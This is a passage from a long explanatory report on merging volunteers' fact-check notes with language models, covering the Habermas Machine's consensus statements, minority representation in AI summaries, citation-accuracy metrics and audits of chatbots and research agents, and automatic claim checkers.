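A model can handle conflicting sources much better when it first identifies the type of conflict or is told what it is. In a test by Cattan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on conflicting opinions and findings rose from 36.2% to 73.3% when it had to classify the conflict before answering, and to 87.9% when it was given the correct label. Having to classify first slightly lowered its success rate on queries with no conflict, from 78.4% to 74.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the answers, but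 its grades matched people's on 89% of a sample of 100.

Labels help a model report a conflict more than they help it decide who is right. In the medical test by Zhang and colleagues, supplying the label and a rule for handling it improved the form of the answers to real conflicts by 10 percentage points, but agreement with the reviewers' conclusions rose by only 0.9. The small gain in agreement matters less for a merged note, which usually needs only to report the dispute accurately. For the nasal spray, a first step could label notes A and B as findings about different groups and note C as inconclusive, and the model could then write its sentence using those labels.

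A system can also check for conflicts after the model has written a draft. Liu and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions, sending any conflicts back to the model for a second attempt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for a more careful prompt alone. But one model, which had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, switched to the wrong answer after rereading the source pages, several of which described chewing as illegal. A model merging volunteers' notes could make the same mistake if several of them repeated a popular error.

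## Whether consensus statements represent the people behind them

Much of the disagreement about lowering the voting age is about values, so the people involved have no evidence to consult that is comparable to the trials of a nasal spray. A summary of their opinions is faithful if it represents what they think, and they are the only authority on what they think.

An obvious check is to show the statement to the people it is meant to represent and ask whether they endorse it. Researchers disagree about how much an endorsement proves. People might endorse a statement because it expresses their views, but they might also do so because it is too vague to reject, seems like a fair compromise, or changed their minds when they read it.

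### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind built the best-known system for writing consensus statements and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 5,734 people in the UK used the system, mostly in groups of five.

Each member of a group privately writes an opinion, averaging about 65 words, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts 16 candidate group statements. For each member, a second, smaller model reads that member's opinion and predicts how they would rank the drafts. A program counts these predicted rankings as votes in an election and keeps the winning draft.

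The system runs this procedure several times, so the group has a few winning drafts to compare. Members rate and rank them, and then each member privately writes a critique of the top one. The models repeat the process with the critiques added. Members rank the revised statements, then choose between the best original and the best revision. One question takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to each other.

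The election uses a rule that keeps similar drafts from splitting the vote. If ten of the 16 drafts were near copies, counting only first choices could split their supporters among them and let a less popular draft win. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay about the system by much of the same team, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit the simulated election, more than the drafting model, for the high endorsement. Supernotes also chooses a draft by predicted votes, an idea taken from this system.

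A 2022 predecessor by Bakker and colleagues predicted how strongly each person would agree with a draft. The researchers tried different ways of combining those predictions, from weighting everyone equally to counting only the member who disagreed most. The essay explains that later work moved to rankings because adding up strengths of agreement assumes that one person's "strongly agree" equals another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. But rankings discard intensity. If three members slightly prefer draft A to draft B and two find A intolerable, the rankings record three against two, just as they would if the two had only slightly preferred B.

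### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators. They recruited 75 groups of six (439 participants took part) and made one random member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, even after the researchers accounted for length (the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105).

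These mediators weren't professionals, and the comparison covers only first drafts because it left out the critique round. The researchers also asked 155 outside raters to judge the statements. The raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority view. Their ratings showed no statistical difference on the two questions closest to faithfulness, which were whether the statements fairly summarized the opinions and whether they included the minority view.

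The critique round gives better evidence that the machine represents people. Across three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply liked whatever came after extra effort, the researchers gave another 245 people revisions that used their critiques alongside statements that did not. The groups still ranked the versions that used the critiques higher.

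Members' opinions also converged. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. A separate 372 people who only read one another's opinions showed no such convergence. The statement may therefore fit the members partly because they were persuaded to move toward it.

The surveys after each round suggest that changes of mind aren't the whole explanation. Participants reported no change of view in 60.3% of cases, yet in 66.6% they chose the group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least 26.9% of cases, participants preferred the machine's wording to their own without reporting a change of view. This may be partly because they had only five minutes to write down their opinions on subjects such as Brexit.

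Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who were demographically representative of the UK, and found similar levels of endorsement. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments.

### How much weight the minority received

Members disagreed at the start in 803 of 1,047 rounds. To see whose views ended up in the group statements, Tessler and colleagues converted every text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. They drew a line from a plain "no" on the question to a plain "yes" and measured where each opinion and each group statement fell along it.

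They then estimated how much the minority's opinions pulled the statement toward their end. Put the majority's average position at 1 and the minority's at −1, and let w be the minority's weight:

statement's position = (1 − w) × 1 + w × (−1) = 1 − 2w

The minority made up 29% of the group on average. The first statements gave it a weight of 0.29, which puts them at 0.42 on this scale. The revised statements gave it a weight of 0.36, which puts them at 0.28. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision incorporates those objections.

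This is good evidence that the machine's statements don't just favor the majority, but weaker evidence that they convey what the minority thinks. The position of an opinion on the line explains only 41% of the variation in how people rated their own stance. The line also doesn't represent people's reasons. Suppose two members oppose votes at 16 because they expect teachers to influence their pupils. A statement that explains this worry could fall at the same point as "Most of us lean toward lowering the voting age, with some reservations", which leaves out their reason.

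### What endorsement can hide

A consensus statement wins endorsement most easily when it is vague. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may get high support but deserves a low score for quality. Employers and unions could both sign it and still disagree about what the wage should be.

Vagueness doesn't seem to have been a big problem in the Habermas Machine experiments, since outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than the human-written ones. But each group had five members, and in the 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing for endorsement in much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

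A consensus statement can also contain a position that nobody stated. Suppose two members want to let 16-year-olds vote, two don't, and one is unsure. The model proposes letting them vote in local elections only, and all five endorse this. A claim that no volunteer made is an error in a merged fact-check, but it may be the most useful sentence in a consensus statement. The essay argues that common ground often involves new framings that go beyond the original opinions.

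If five people accept a proposal to let 16-year-olds vote in local elections without being convinced of it, a summary can accurately say that all five accepted it. But "The group believes 16-year-olds should vote in local elections" would be false, and a city council that read only that sentence would be misled about its residents' views.

In a 2024 essay, Tessler and colleagues wrote that people may endorse a statement because they think a fair process produced it, not because it fully matches their view. They define common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not it is a deep personal belief. This seems a reasonable defense of the machine as an aid to negotiation, but it also means that endorsement doesn't show that a statement expresses its endorsers' views.

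Many treaty bodies pass a proposal if nobody blocks it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) uses game theory to show that a proposal can pass this way without any active supporters. A country that stands aside may mildly favor the proposal, reluctantly accept it, or oppose it but fear the consequences of a veto, and the record looks the same in each case. The Habermas Machine does better because members explicitly rate their endorsement. However, its elections only find the draft that a group prefers to the others. A group that dislikes every draft still gets a winner, so anyone who publishes the winner should publish the ratings too.

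### The objection to seeking agreement

Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, a 2025 political theory paper, argues that the design leaves no room for a group to conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. Participants only write twice and evaluate twice, always alone, and never have to defend a reason to someone who rejects it. A review, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), describes a related objection by Volpe, who points out that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for a certain kind of discussion, not as its goal.

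The essay partly answers this objection by noting that a group statement can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", so the format can record disagreement. But the model has to draft such a statement, and it then has to win the election. Members might well prefer a warmer text that plays down the dispute.

The essay also defends keeping participants apart, because people may write more honestly if nobody is watching. That is plausible, but participants who are kept apart can't question one another's reasons. The 372 people who only read each other's opinions didn't debate them, so their results don't show whether participants should be kept apart either.

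Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, make a more technical criticism. The election is fair to every member, but it can only choose among drafts that the model wrote. If all 16 drafts leave out a member's main concern, no way of counting votes will restore it. (Members can restore it themselves in the critique round, if they are willing to complain.)

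Blair and Larson instead apply fairness while generating the text. They represent each member with a language model given that person's opinion, and the model scores every possible next word by how likely it would be to write it. A search then looks for the statement that maximizes the lowest total score from any member. This approach produced better results for the worst-represented member than the Habermas Machine did. But the members are models standing in for people, so researchers still need to test whether real people would notice the improvement.

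### Several statements instead of one

A group that disagrees could publish several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to choose such a set, called a slate, so that every large enough subgroup with a shared view gets a statement it likes.

Their guarantee applies to a slate of k statements for n people, in which each statement is assigned to represent n/k of them, rounded up or down. The slate fails if there is some other statement, some score, and a group of at least n/k people who would all rate that other statement at or above the score but rate their assigned statements below it.

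Suppose a slate of three statements represents 12 residents, with four people assigned to each statement. Eight residents want more buses and four want lower fares. Three statements about buses would fail the guarantee, because the four who want lower fares would each rate their assigned statement 2 out of 5 and "Cut the fares" 5 out of 5. Two statements about buses and one about fares would pass, as long as the eight are happy with theirs. If only three people wanted lower fares, the guarantee would not cover them, because a group needs four members to claim a statement.

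Under the same definition, a single statement gives little protection. With k = 1, only all 12 residents together can object, and they would need an alternative that each of them rates above the highest rating anyone gave the current statement. A statement that eight people love and four hate therefore passes easily.

A slate can still mislead readers about how many people hold each view. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) describes a slate with one statement for a position and one against it, which suggests equal support even if far more people hold one of the views. The paper's stronger guarantee gives each opinion space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. If 90% hold one view, the other 10% would get about 20 words of a 200-word slate.

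The guarantee also depends on the models. Blair and Larson point out that Fish and colleagues ask a language model for the statement that best meets a given goal and assume that it succeeds. If the model fails to write a statement that the four fare-cutters would rate 5, the slate may look fair only because that statement is missing.

### Summarizing Polis conversations

Polis, an online consultation tool, keeps even more of the disagreement. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, and software groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree and disagree. Some Polis conversations have involved tens of thousands of people, thousands of statements and millions of votes, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024). Few people can read that much, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that models could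 do the reading and sorting that now takes teams of trained facilitators.

Polis participants vote on statements, so a summarizer doesn't have to predict what they think of those statements. But nobody has voted on the summary itself. In 2023 Small and colleagues studied the use of language models with Polis, and later researchers cite their paper for the risk that models over-represent majority views and neglect minority ones.

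An accurate summary could still hide disagreement between groups. In a hypothetical consultation of 1,000 people, 800 belong to a group in which 95% want longer library hours, and 200 belong to a group in which only 20% do. Overall support is 80%, so "Residents broadly support longer library hours" is true, but it leaves out that most of the smaller group is against them, which is what Polis is designed to show.

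### How well models represent minority opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this by collecting 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and having five models summarize them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. They separately rated how informative, neutral and suitable for policymaking the summary was. Asking about representation and approval separately avoids the ambiguity of a single endorsement rating.

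The researchers then trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 models. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. A correlation of 0.48 is too weak to trust the score for one person's opinion, but the scores are more useful when averaged over hundreds of opinions.

The researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. All the models represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for the question about tariffs and about 0.02 for the one about how AI changes people's lives. Given how the researchers scaled the ratings, 0.08 is about 0.6 points on the original five-point scale, about the same as the gap between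 the best and worst models.

The researchers also used software to pick out unusual opinions. Models represented these less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, while random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

Fewer than 10% of the people in either minority were also in the other. One opinion that the software picked out came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. One self-described minority opinion was that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and more data was needed. Many others had written something similar, and the researchers suspect that summaries leave out such opinions because people express them hesitantly. Factual summaries lose caveats in a similar way, but here the doubt is the whole opinion.

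A summary for policymakers can probably leave out details like the kombucha. Part of the measured gap is therefore reasonable compression, and part arises because a view held by few people should get fewer words. The scores don't distinguish a minority view that got one short sentence from one that the summary left out. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Splitting a large group into small ones might help. The 2026 essay describes a hypothetical case with 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine writes a statement for each table, merges these statements in clusters of ten, then merges the results. Residents can inspect the text at every level, which makes it easier to catch an invented opinion.

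But the tables could also hide a minority view. If 100 of the residents share an unpopular view and one sits at each table, every table has a lone dissenter. A model that drops lone dissenters would leave the view out of every table's statement, and readers of those statements would not know that a tenth of the residents shared it. Seating some like-minded people together, or counting similar objections across tables before merging, would reduce this risk.

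### Asking the people themselves

Members of a small group can read a statement and object to it, but organizers of a large consultation may be tempted to rely on predictions of what people would endorse. The essay warns that these predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views, and suggests letting participants see and correct them.

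*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and coming back to a discussion takes time that many people don't have. Agreement between representatives is weak evidence that the people agree. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave groups of AI agents the beliefs that real participants had brought to a discussion of a logic puzzle. The agents reached full consensus much more often than the humans had. Excluding people who hadn't taken part in the discussion narrowed the gap, but it remained substantial. The size of the gap could be quite different for political questions, which, unlike the puzzle, may not have a right answer.

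*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project in which Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders voted on joint statements that AI and human experts had helped prepare. Every participant rated their agreement with every statement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements by how much they agreed with them. No model predicted or interpreted the votes. The results show how many people on each side accept each statement, but not what the statements left out.

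Participants are the best people to notice an omission, if they can see how their words were used. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants in an AI-supported decision process connected feeling heard with being able to express themselves and seeing how their contributions were used. They wanted to know who had voted and how, and they wanted the result explained, ideally in participants' own words. Citations linking each sentence of a consensus statement to the opinions behind it would meet part of that request. An organizer could also show each participant the final statement beside their original opinion and ask "Can you accept this?" and "What is missing that matters to you?"

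## Whether citations show who said what

A citation in a consensus statement helps a participant see how the organizer used people's words only if it leads to the right opinion. The case for traceable merging therefore depends on accurate citations. If citations often led to opinions that didn't support the sentence, the merged text would look checked when nobody had checked it.

### Scoring citations

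Researchers usually grade citations with two scores from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statements.

To calculate recall, a program joins the passages that each sentence cites into one text. The sentence passes if an entailment model decides that this text entails it. A sentence with no citation fails. A citation counts toward precision only if its sentence passed and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages still support the sentence.

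The three notes about poisoned tap water can serve as an example. Volunteer A reported the burst pipe and the town's May 3 advice to boil water, B the 12 people treated for stomach illness by May 6, and C the health department's nine cases. Suppose a model merges the notes into four sentences with six citations:

| Sentence | Cites | Fully backed? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town told residents on May 3 to boil their water. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
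| A pipe had burst, and the hospital had treated 12 people by May 6. | A, B | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The hospital's patients had a stomach illness. | B, C | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The health department has counted nine cases. | B | No | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 4/6, or about 67%. In the second sentence, each note supports only half of the claim, so both are needed and both citations count. In the third, B's note is enough and C's adds nothing. The last sentence accurately reports what C wrote but cites B, so it scores zero, just as a claim the model had made up would.

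These scores don't measure whether a summary credits everyone who made a claim, which matters a great deal in a merged fact-check. Suppose a fourth volunteer had also reported the advice to boil water. The first sentence would still get full marks for citing A alone, because recall here measures only whether each statement has enough backing, but readers would think only one person had reported the advice. The precision rule can even penalize crediting more people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it overlooks partial support, so a citation to a volunteer who made half of a claim counts as irrelevant if another cited volunteer made all of it.

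A model can also get high citation scores by covering very little. Gao and colleagues tested answers that contained only the first two sentences of the top search result, with a citation to that result. The citation scores were almost perfect, but the answers left out much of what the question asked for. A model that merges notes could also score well by copying one volunteer's note and ignoring the rest.

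Researchers built the SummHay documents for *Summary of a Haystack*, a 2024 test. It scores a summary on how many of the planned insights it covers and whether it cites the right documents for each. Guan's tests on news stories later measured much the same thing.

The original ALCE scores are now mainly of historical interest. On questions with several correct answers, ChatGPT had 73.6% citation recall and 72.5% citation precision, and GPT-4 did about as well. On questions from a Reddit forum that need longer explanations, about half of each model's answers lacked full support. When ChatGPT answered the first kind of question from memory and a program added citations afterwards, citation recall fell to 26.7% but the answers were nearly as accurate, so a correct answer is poor evidence that its citations are correct.

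Improving one score can also lower the other. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used a smaller, specially trained model to redo the citations in answers by Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. Precision rose from 58% to 66%, but recall fell from 61% to 55%. A system that cites a source only when it closely matches the sentence will make fewer wrong citations but leave more sentences without enough support.

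One of Gao and colleagues' methods would suit Supernotes well. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, which raised average recall to 84.8%. Selecting answers by the same measure inflates that figure, but human judges also found the citations better. The Supernotes system already writes up to 100 candidates per post, so it could reject badly cited ones before predicting votes.

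### Four ways a citation can fail

A link that doesn't open is the easiest failure to notice. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied health notes on X, found in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* that only 40% to 70% of the web addresses from models without internet access led to a working page. For each model, they found archived copies of at most 6.5% of the dead links, so the models had probably invented most of the rest. GPT-4 with web search didn't have this problem.

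AI assistants were still inventing links in 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a large test of AI assistants with the BBC. Its report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), describes plausible links from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT to pages that never existed. Some appeared to lead to the broadcasters' own sites. Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had deleted stories on divisive subjects without explanation.

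A link can also lead to a real page that doesn't support the statement. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT about China's exports, many of the figures in the answer were in neither of its sources. Finland's Yle called references "ceremonial citations" when they make an answer look thoroughly researched but don't support the claims beside them. A program that only tests whether links work would accept all of these citations.

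Sometimes a summary gets the claim right but credits the wrong source. One Gemini answer evaluated by the Canadian broadcaster CBC included the statement that "CBC News emphasizes" the role of climate change in the Los Angeles fires, but none of the answer's five links led to CBC. CBC's evaluators could trace the view only to interviews with experts, so even a link to the CBC story would have left the reader with the wrong idea of who held it.

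Models also make this mistake when they merge other models' notes. Some research agents (AI systems that search for information and write reports on their own) have several models do the searching and an "orchestrator" combine their notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes an orchestrator that cited a survey report for figures on how long central banks hold certain investments, although the figures came from a note that cited a different World Bank document. In another case, the orchestrator paraphrased a note about a 1992 Berkshire shareholder letter and dropped the citation. These two cases don't show how often this happens, but the task is close to merging volunteers' notes.

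In the fourth failure, the cited page exists and supports the statement, but the model didn't use the page to write it, and nothing in the text shows this.

### Citing a source the model didn't use

A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training and then look for a document to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They count a citation as correct if the document supports the statement, and as faithful if the document also helped cause the model to write it. This differs from the faithfulness of a summary, which means that the summary matches its sources.

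Nobody can see this difference by reading the answer, so Wallat and colleagues tested for it. They had Command R+, which Cohere trained to write cited answers, answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The phrase isn't a claim on its own, so a model that cites passages for their meaning should ignore it.

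Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but the first answer hadn't cited it, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, and added a comparison without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although it still had access to the article about Ledger.

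When they planted words in relevant passages that the first answer hadn't cited, the citation moved for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages. That is far below the 57% for Command R+, but the models, prompts and scoring all differed. One version of the test can mislead, because if the first answer already cites a passage for another claim, the second answer will probably cite it somewhere too. Counting any such citation gave rates of 79% to 90% with the planted words and 100% without them.

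Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one.

Khan and Bhuyan summarize their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. That seems too strong, because the test measures how often a planted phrase draws a citation away, and most documents contain no planted phrases. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the planted words really are in the altered passage, so a model told to answer from the passages may be following instructions when it cites that one. They didn't check by hand how often this was the better explanation.

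The result still points to a risk for merged notes, because notes on the same post share names and phrases without anyone planting them. A model that matches wording could easily attribute one volunteer's claim to another.

How much an unfaithful citation matters depends on how the citation is used. Two volunteers denied that Biden could cancel medical debt. If a model took the claim from the first and cited the second, a reader could still confirm that a volunteer had made it, but a platform that awarded credit by citation would credit the wrong person.

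### Audits of news and medical answers

In a study by the EBU and the BBC, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, working in 14 languages. Journalists at the broadcasters graded the 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and a significant problem with sources in 31%.

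Gemini accounts for much of the second figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. It made wrong or unverifiable claims about its sources in 54%, such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with no link to RTVE. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers.

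Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and EBU suggests that Gemini may have complied by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. The graders had a stake in the result, since broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work. The 31% combines missing sources with wrong ones, so it can't be converted into recall or precision.

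The BBC had run a smaller test a few months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% on the BBC's questions. The EBU said in its press release on the study that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television still used the October 2025 figures in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The assistants have changed a good deal since October 2025, so the rates for individual products are probably out of date.

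For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. Several also gave rules from one part of the UK as though they applied everywhere, leaving out conditions as summaries also do.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked medical answers more systematically in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, using a tool called SourceCheckup to test seven models on 800 questions. In the 2024 version of the study, GPT-4 wrote each question from a medical web page, split the models' answers into single statements, and compared every statement with every page the answer cited. GPT-4's judgments matched the majority view of three doctors on 88% of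 284 statements, a higher rate than the doctors' average agreement with one another.

Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that none of the cited pages supported. GPT-4o with web search was among the better systems, but about 30% of its statements lacked support and nearly half of its answers weren't fully supported.

These two figures imply that the unsupported statements are concentrated in certain answers. In one sample from the 2024 study, answers had between four and five statements each. If GPT-4o's answers were similar and 30% of statements failed at random, only about a fifth of the answers would have passed, but slightly more than half did. So a reader who finds one bad citation in an answer has some reason to suspect the others.

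SourceCheckup passes a statement if any page cited anywhere in the answer supports it, because the team found it hard to determine which source went with which statement. An answer could therefore attach every claim to the wrong page and still get a perfect score. Applied to merged notes, the same rule would pass a claim if any volunteer had made it, even if the summary named the wrong one.

### Audits of research agents

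Research agents cite far more sources than a chatbot does. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) audited these agents along with generative search engines, which answer a query in prose with links, and found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The agents could cite very thoroughly, but large shares of their statements had no support in the sources they listed, and they gave mostly one side on debate questions.

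Liu, Zhang and Liang had people evaluate generative search engines in 2023. Gao and colleagues built ALCE partly because such human checks were expensive and hard to repeat. Automatic scoring made larger audits possible, but their results still conflict.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes two tests. The first used 100 PhD-level research tasks, and the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The second used 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, and the best system scored 65% on citation quality. It graded answers against detailed criteria, so a system could lose points for reasons other than an unsupported claim. The range from 40% to 94% therefore reflects differences between the tests as well as between the systems.

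*Who is the Agent to Blame?* also describes an agent that cited too few sources in its notes, before any merging. The agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The page it cited didn't contain the percentage, which came from a LinkedIn post and another PwC article that the agent had read but not cited. An orchestrator that faithfully copied this note and its citation would repeat the error.

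*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each important claim to specific evidence and show contradictions between sources instead of smoothing them over. It also argues that citations should be quick to check, since people may otherwise not check them.

### Whether readers open citations

Most people probably don't check citations. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Even they may not click often, or compare the page with the claim when they do. *Revealed*, by the British think tank IPPR, reports that Google users are almost half as likely to click on news links when an AI summary appears above the results.

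This is unsurprising, because people who use AI to save time have little reason to open its sources. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 64% gave faster, easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while 21% said they got more reliable information. Yet 75% of those who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers.

Citations may raise trust even when nobody opens them. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey that linked trust in AI answers to the news outlets they cite. If readers respond to a familiar name, a wrong citation to the BBC could reassure them as much as a correct one. Errors can also reduce trust in the outlet itself. In a BBC survey cited in the EBU report, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news outlet less if an AI summary of its work contained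 errors.

In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said they looked at a model's references to judge whether the sources were reliable, and that this gave them a sense of security. Even a careful reader can miss a misattribution this way, because a respected journal can be cited for a claim that doesn't appear in it. A doctor would have to read the relevant passage to find out.

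None of these surveys shows how wrong citations affect trust, because none compares them with correct ones. An experiment could show people the same merged note with correct citation markers, with the markers swapped between volunteers, or with no markers. The researchers would record who opened the original notes and how much each group trusted the text. If swapped markers raised trust as much as correct ones, platforms couldn't rely on readers to check the markers and would have to do it themselves before publication.

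Citations can be useful even if very few people open them. On Community Notes, a rater who compares a merged note with its sources can vote against it before the public sees it, and one good objection might alert others. But this only works if raters check the sources, and they approved many health notes that misused theirs. Citations to exact passages should help because they are much quicker to check.

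### From cited answers to merged notes

Most of these audits test a harder task than merging. An assistant that answers a question has to find its sources, and some of its failures come from the search, such as when it finds a satirical broadcast, a page behind a paywall, or nothing. A model that merges five notes already has its sources, and a program can reject any citation marker that doesn't match one of them, which prevents citations to invented sources. The high failure rates for medical answers or for Gemini's news answers therefore can't be used to estimate how often citations in merged notes fail.

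The risk of crediting the wrong person may be higher, however, because volunteers who correct the same post may make nearly the same point in nearly the same words, whereas web pages about a topic often differ a lot. Small differences then matter, such as whether a volunteer wrote that Biden can't cancel medical debt or that he isn't going to. The audits of assistants and agents rarely test for this, and they don't measure whether an answer cites everyone who made a claim.

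A summary can also misreport a source's silence as a claim. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and wrote that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A model that merges several people's claims could make the same mistake with a volunteer who didn't address a point, for instance by writing that "two volunteers dispute the figure" when only one had mentioned it.

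Merged notes also need two citations where an assistant's answer usually needs one. The first is a marker linking the merged sentence to a volunteer's note, and the second is the note's own link to a web page. The marker can be right even when the link is not, as when a sentence about Biden's lack of power correctly cites the second volunteer, whose only source was a joke web address. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health information, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. The second volunteer's note would pass the first two tests as evidence of what that volunteer wrote, but fail the third as evidence about the law.

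Errors at the two steps add up. In Guan's tests, the cited passages fully supported 89% of claims, and about 75% of the approved health notes on X used their own sources properly. If both rates applied to a merged health note and the errors were independent, about two-thirds of its claims would be well supported by both the volunteers' notes and the web pages those notes cite. Readers who opened only the volunteers' notes would find most of the errors from merging, but they would have to open the cited web pages too to find the volunteers' own mistakes.

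## How well automatic checks catch the errors

Few readers open citations, but supporters of merging can argue that software could instead compare each merged note with the original notes and remove the errors before publication.

Automatic checkers work moderately well on unsupported claims. On the main public benchmark, one of the best checkers as of November 2026 caught 77% of them and wrongly flagged 18% of supported claims. Checks for lost caveats catch far fewer errors, and the benchmark barely tests the problems created by merging several sources.

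### From a summary to a verdict

The standard procedure has four steps. A model splits the summary into single claims. A program then searches the sources for passages relevant to each claim. A checker, which may be a small entailment model or a large general-purpose model, scores how likely the passages are to entail the claim. The system accepts claims that score above a threshold and revises or deletes the rest, or sends them to a person.

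*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) showed that whole sentences are a poor unit for checking faithfulness. In the study, people checked biographies by early commercial models against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A single verdict on such a sentence would either reject supported facts or pass unsupported ones. FActScore instead reports the share of facts that the source supports, which was 58% for ChatGPT at the time.

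Splitting a sentence into separate claims helps a reviewer locate an error, but it doesn't reliably make verdicts more accurate. In *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of small checkers, splitting raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points but lowered the accuracy of the study's best model by 1.4 points. Splitting can also hide an error. Suppose a model merges the nasal spray notes into "A trial in children found that the spray shortened colds." A careless split produces "A trial tested the spray in children", which note B supports, and "A trial found that the spray shortened colds", which note A supports. Both claims pass, although the full sentence contradicts note B. The method in *TriQua* (2026) reduces this risk by keeping details such as context, cause and provenance attached to the fact they qualify.

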